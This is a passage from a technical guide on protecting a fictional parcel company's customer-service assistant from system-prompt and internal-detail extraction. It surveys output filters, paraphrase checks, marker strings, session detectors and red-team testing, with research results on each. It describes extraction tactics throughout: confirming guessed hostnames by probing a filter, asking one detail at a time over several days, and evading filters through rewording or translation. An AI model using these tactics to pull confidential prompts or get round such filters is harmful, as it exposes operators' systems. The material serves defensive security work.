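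The runtime should also limit what error messages disclose to the model. When the claims database doesn't respond, the runtime can give the model a short notice that claims are unavailable, with a random reference number, and log the full error under that number. The customer can quote the number to staff. The runtime should still pass on errors that the model can correct, such as a delivery date in the past. Programmers have to sort errors into these two groups, and any error they haven't foreseen should produce the short notice.

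### Approved fields and lists of identifiers

Even if the runtime sends the browser only approved fields, the reply itself can contain internal details, so the runtime should also check it against a list of known internal identifiers. The list has to be specific. Blocking `tracking_number` with its underscore would rarely block a legitimate reply, but a filter that ignored punctuation would also match "tracking number" and block a large share of useful answers. `prod-eu` and `.larkway.internal` are safer entries because customers never need them.

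Blocking a reply can confirm a guess. If a customer gets the model to repeat several possible server names and the filter stops only one reply, she learns which name is real. Larkway can reduce this risk by blocking every name that ends in `.larkway.internal`, whether or not the server exists.

A filter can also block any reply that shares a long enough run of text with the system prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested such a filter in their early study of prompt extraction and concluded that it was not enough to prevent extraction in general. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, the same kind of filter, triggered by five matching tokens in a row, protected 42.8% of prompts. Protection fell as model size increased, from 64 of 88 prompts on the model with 3.8 billion parameters to 36 on the one with 8 billion and 13 on the one with 70 billion. Zhuang and colleagues explain that larger models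 are better at following a request to disguise the text. Exact matching may therefore become less effective as assistants improve.

The filter also produced many false alarms on mathematical problems, reducing performance to 38% of the original with the largest model and 5% with the middle one. The system prompts for this task contained worked examples, and a correct solution probably often repeats five tokens from one of them. Larkway would have a similar problem if its system prompt contained the refund policy in the words the assistant is supposed to use with customers.

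### Paraphrase, translation and similarity checks

Exact-word matching fails when a reply gives the same information in other words. To measure this, Zhuang and colleagues had a model rephrase the system prompts, then extracted the rephrased versions and compared them with the originals. A word-overlap test with a 90% threshold found no leaks in any of the five tasks, while a comparison of meaning found leaks in 80% to 100% of the prompts.

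Names are harder to reword than instructions. A German reply about Larkway's claims system would still contain the word "PostgreSQL", and a hostname is the same in every language. A filter can miss even these if the model spells them differently. It will miss a German sentence saying that claims are stored in a separate database, unless that sentence is on its list.

Nayan and colleagues compared several defences against LeakAgent, the program that learns to extract prompts. They ran LeakAgent against four small or old models, from GPT-2 to Qwen 2.5, and examined the text it reconstructed. The table gives the range across the four models. AdvGuard, their own system, compares a user's messages with one another.

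| Defence | Contained the whole prompt | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Output filter | 9% to 33% | 0.33 to 0.63 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1% to 14% | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 0% to 3% | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 1% to 9% | 0.02 to 0.25 |

The output filter removed most complete copies, but the remaining text was still fairly similar to the prompt. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes replacing the prompt with an unreadable equivalent, much as ProxyPrompt does.

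*PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a statistical test of how likely the model was to write a given reply. If the test indicates a leak, the model writes the reply again with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. The user gets the new reply and doesn't see that a filter intervened. But the new reply lacks the real prompt's guidance, so a false alarm at Larkway could produce a polite reply that ignores the refund policy. PromptKeeper also needs statistics from the model that some commercial APIs don't supply.

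A simpler way to catch paraphrases is to block any reply that is close enough in meaning to the protected text, but this also blocks some harmless replies about the same subject, as the tests of ProxyPrompt illustrate. Zhuang and colleagues counted a sentence as leaked only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.4 and each sentence logically implied the other. For one set of 20 prompts on the smallest model, the average similarity was 0.49, but none of the 20 met both conditions. A filter using only the 0.4 threshold would have flagged many of those texts.

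Ordinary customer service would be harder still. The description of `open_claim` says it files a claim for a lost or damaged parcel. "I can file a claim for your damaged parcel" means almost the same thing, and customers need to hear it. Larkway could use a similarity check for internal procedures that no customer should see, and exclude tool descriptions. Sending flagged replies to staff instead of blocking them would spare customers the errors but let leaks through.

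### Marker strings

A marker string is a random code that a developer places in a confidential text so that copies of the text are easy to recognise. Suppose Larkway adds a different 16-character code to its system prompt, its tool descriptions and each internal procedure. If one of the codes appears in a reply, an outgoing tool call or a public collection of leaked prompts, staff know which text was copied.

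The developer should not label the code as secret. In the tests by Serpa and colleagues, 50 models kept their codes secret. A model like these might copy the rest of the prompt but leave out the code, which would hide the leak from Larkway. Even an unlabelled code reveals only copies that include it, and a paraphrase or a two-sentence extract usually will not.

A marker can also be a false hostname. If a developer puts `claims-db-07.larkway.internal` in the system prompt and no such server exists, a lookup of that name inside the company's network is a strong sign that someone has read the prompt and is already on the network. But the assistant may mention the false server to a customer who asks an honest question, or a new employee may waste time looking for it.

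Markers don't stop a disclosure unless a filter blocks replies that contain them, and by then the model may have sent other parts of the text in earlier replies. They are mainly useful for finding out that a leak has happened.

### Logs, repeated questions and authorised tests

Filters that check each reply separately can miss people who ask for one detail at a time. In the tests above, AdvGuard limited leaks about as well as defences that check the prompt or the replies. It added an average of 33 milliseconds to each message, and at least 99 milliseconds to the slowest 1%. Once it classifies a group of messages as an attack, it blocks the rest of the session, even for an honest customer whose messages it misclassifies.

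AdvGuard does not link separate accounts, and it cannot detect instructions that arrive through documents or tools. It also clears its records at intervals, for example every 24 hours, so the shop owner who learned about Larkway's systems over a week would start each day with a clean record.

Larkway could also run a weekly program that checks replies against its list of internal details and counts how many different ones each account has received. A tool name, an environment name and a hostname would count as three, however often each appeared. The program doesn't need to guess why somebody asked. Like all exact matching, it misses details that have been reworded. It also finds a leak only after it has happened, but staff can then change the assistant's context to reduce further leaks.

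Larkway should restrict access to the logs and delete them after a set period. They record every context in full, including customers' addresses and any internal details, so an outsider who reached them would learn far more than the assistant could disclose in a chat.

Larkway's security staff can test whether these measures work together by questioning a copy of the assistant, causing tool errors on purpose, and inspecting the browser traffic and outgoing calls as well as the replies. They need permission from Larkway's management and from any outside company whose live service the test would reach, such as the one that runs the address checker. If they use a test copy of the outside service, they don't need that company's permission.

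To be 95% confident that one kind of question leaks a detail less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 independent attempts without a leak, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. They must repeat the test for each kind of question, and again whenever the model, the system prompt or a tool changes. Testing ten kinds of question takes 2,990 attempts, which a program can run overnight.

### The redesigned parcel assistant

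Larkway's original context contained seven architecture details when the customer sent her first message, and eight after her claim failed. The table shows what happens to each detail in a redesigned version.

| Detail | Still in the context? | What Larkway changed |
|---|---|---|
| `track_parcel` | Yes | Nothing, because the name matches a service on the website |
| `reschedule_delivery` | Yes | The runtime checks that the parcel belongs to the customer |
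| `open_claim` | Only after the customer goes to the claims page | The runtime loads the tool when she needs it |
| `tracking_number` | Yes | Nothing, because the model has to pass on the number she types |
| `depot_code` | No | The runtime looks up the depot from the parcel's record |
| `prod-eu` | No | The runtime writes it in the log |
| `claims-db-02.larkway.internal` | No | The runtime replaces the error with a short notice |
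| PostgreSQL | No | A developer removed it from the tool's description |

Three of the eight details are now in the context at the start, and four after the customer goes to the claims page. The tracking tool's results must also leave out the depot code, or the code would return to the context through them.

In the same conversation, the customer asks for delivery on Friday, and the model now calls `track_parcel` and then `reschedule_delivery`. The runtime finds the depot itself and books the new day. She then tries to claim for the broken parcel on the claims page, and the database again fails to respond. The assistant apologises, says that claims are unavailable and gives her a reference number. If she asks for the name of the server, the model does not have it. It could invent one, but the filter on `.larkway.internal` would block the most likely inventions, as well as any real name that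 had been reintroduced by mistake.

Someone who extracts all four remaining details learns that the assistant can track parcels, move deliveries and open claims, and that it uses tracking numbers. A visitor to the website can find out nearly all of this. The exact names could still help someone write an injection, so the redesign also needs the ownership checks.

This required some programming from Larkway, added a step for staff who investigate errors, and means the assistant can't open a claim from the tracking page. New tools will raise the count again. The address checker would add its name and at least two parameters. A customer can still notice that tracking works while claims are down and conclude that the two run on separate systems. To hide that, Larkway would have to take its tracking service offline whenever the claims database failed.
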